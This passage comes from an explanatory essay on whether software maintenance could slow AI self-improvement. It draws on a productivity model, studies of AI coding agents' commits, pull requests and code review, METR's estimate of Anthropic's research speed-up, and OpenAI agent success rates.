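Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives development and testing, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a is 0.3, χ is 0.8 and σ is 0.2, so R is 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 1.2. If maintenance halves the speed of all research, R is still 1.2, and the AI improves more slowly but still amplifies its own progress. If the code becomes so tangled that only 60% of each gain survives, R falls to 0.9 and each improvement has less effect than the one before.

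Burtsev also shows that R can exceed 1 for a while and then fall as progress gets harder, so a period of self-amplification may not last. Rapid progress doesn't prove that an AI has escaped the maintenance burden, because a company with enough money can progress quickly even while R is below 1.

### More code, fewer extra releases

If maintenance were holding software back, a large increase in coding might produce a much smaller increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. By the time developers were using autonomous agents, their commits had risen by up to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, they started 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Each release therefore involved about twice as many commits.

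The gap was even wider for lines of code. IT Brew reports that agents working alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. A standard formula for output with this elasticity, giving equal weight to AI effort A and human effort H, is

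output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling AI effort (A) raises output to about 1.21, and unlimited AI effort would raise it only to 1.26.

Maintenance could be one of these bottlenecks, but so could reviewing code or deciding what to build. A release can also contain much more than it used to. Quartz notes that the study covered public projects and that some of the new code may not have shipped yet. Measuring how much of the gap is due to maintenance would require a record of how developers spent their time.

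*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed records from one software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that engineers completed. By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many. After adjusting for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the number by 1.46.

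Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Lehman would have expected a difference like this. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the company may have wanted fewer changes to its older code. The study also compares old code with new code at one company, so it doesn't show that any particular program got harder to change.

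These records come closer than the others to measuring the maintenance burden. Pull requests for routine maintenance, such as tests and clean-up, grew at the same rate as pull requests overall. Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, so fixes per feature rose by about a quarter. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They also counted pull requests rather than hours of work.

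Some of the maintenance burden may have been postponed. At the company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a much larger sample, where reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines whether or not AI had written the code. Reviewing a new feature is part of the work of adding it, but cutting back on review can leave problems for later, much as skipping upkeep does. The share of changes that the company's developers had to reverse stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but only weak evidence on whether the code is getting harder to change.

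### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models were speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine its internal data. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research.

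This doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in August. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, slightly below Anthropic's threshold.

A steeply rising maintenance burden would have slowed progress unless something else more than made up for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is the best evidence so far against an imminent slowdown from maintenance. However, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR found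 most useful.

Even if the estimate is right, it measures the net effect of everything that sped up or slowed down research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that research work itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two, because AI's help doesn't directly supply more chips or data and the easiest ideas are found first. If progress rose with the square root of research work, for example, doubling progress would take four times as much work. Maintenance could account for some of the gap between work and progress, but progress figures don't show how much of it came from maintenance rather than from ideas that were harder to find or experiments that had to wait for computers.

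OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents raised their estimated success rate from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs OpenAI's models. Watching for faults is a form of upkeep, so agents may already be able to take over some of the maintenance burden. They seem much less reliable at changing a large existing system, where Lehman expected difficulty to build up, though the coding tasks may simply have been harder.
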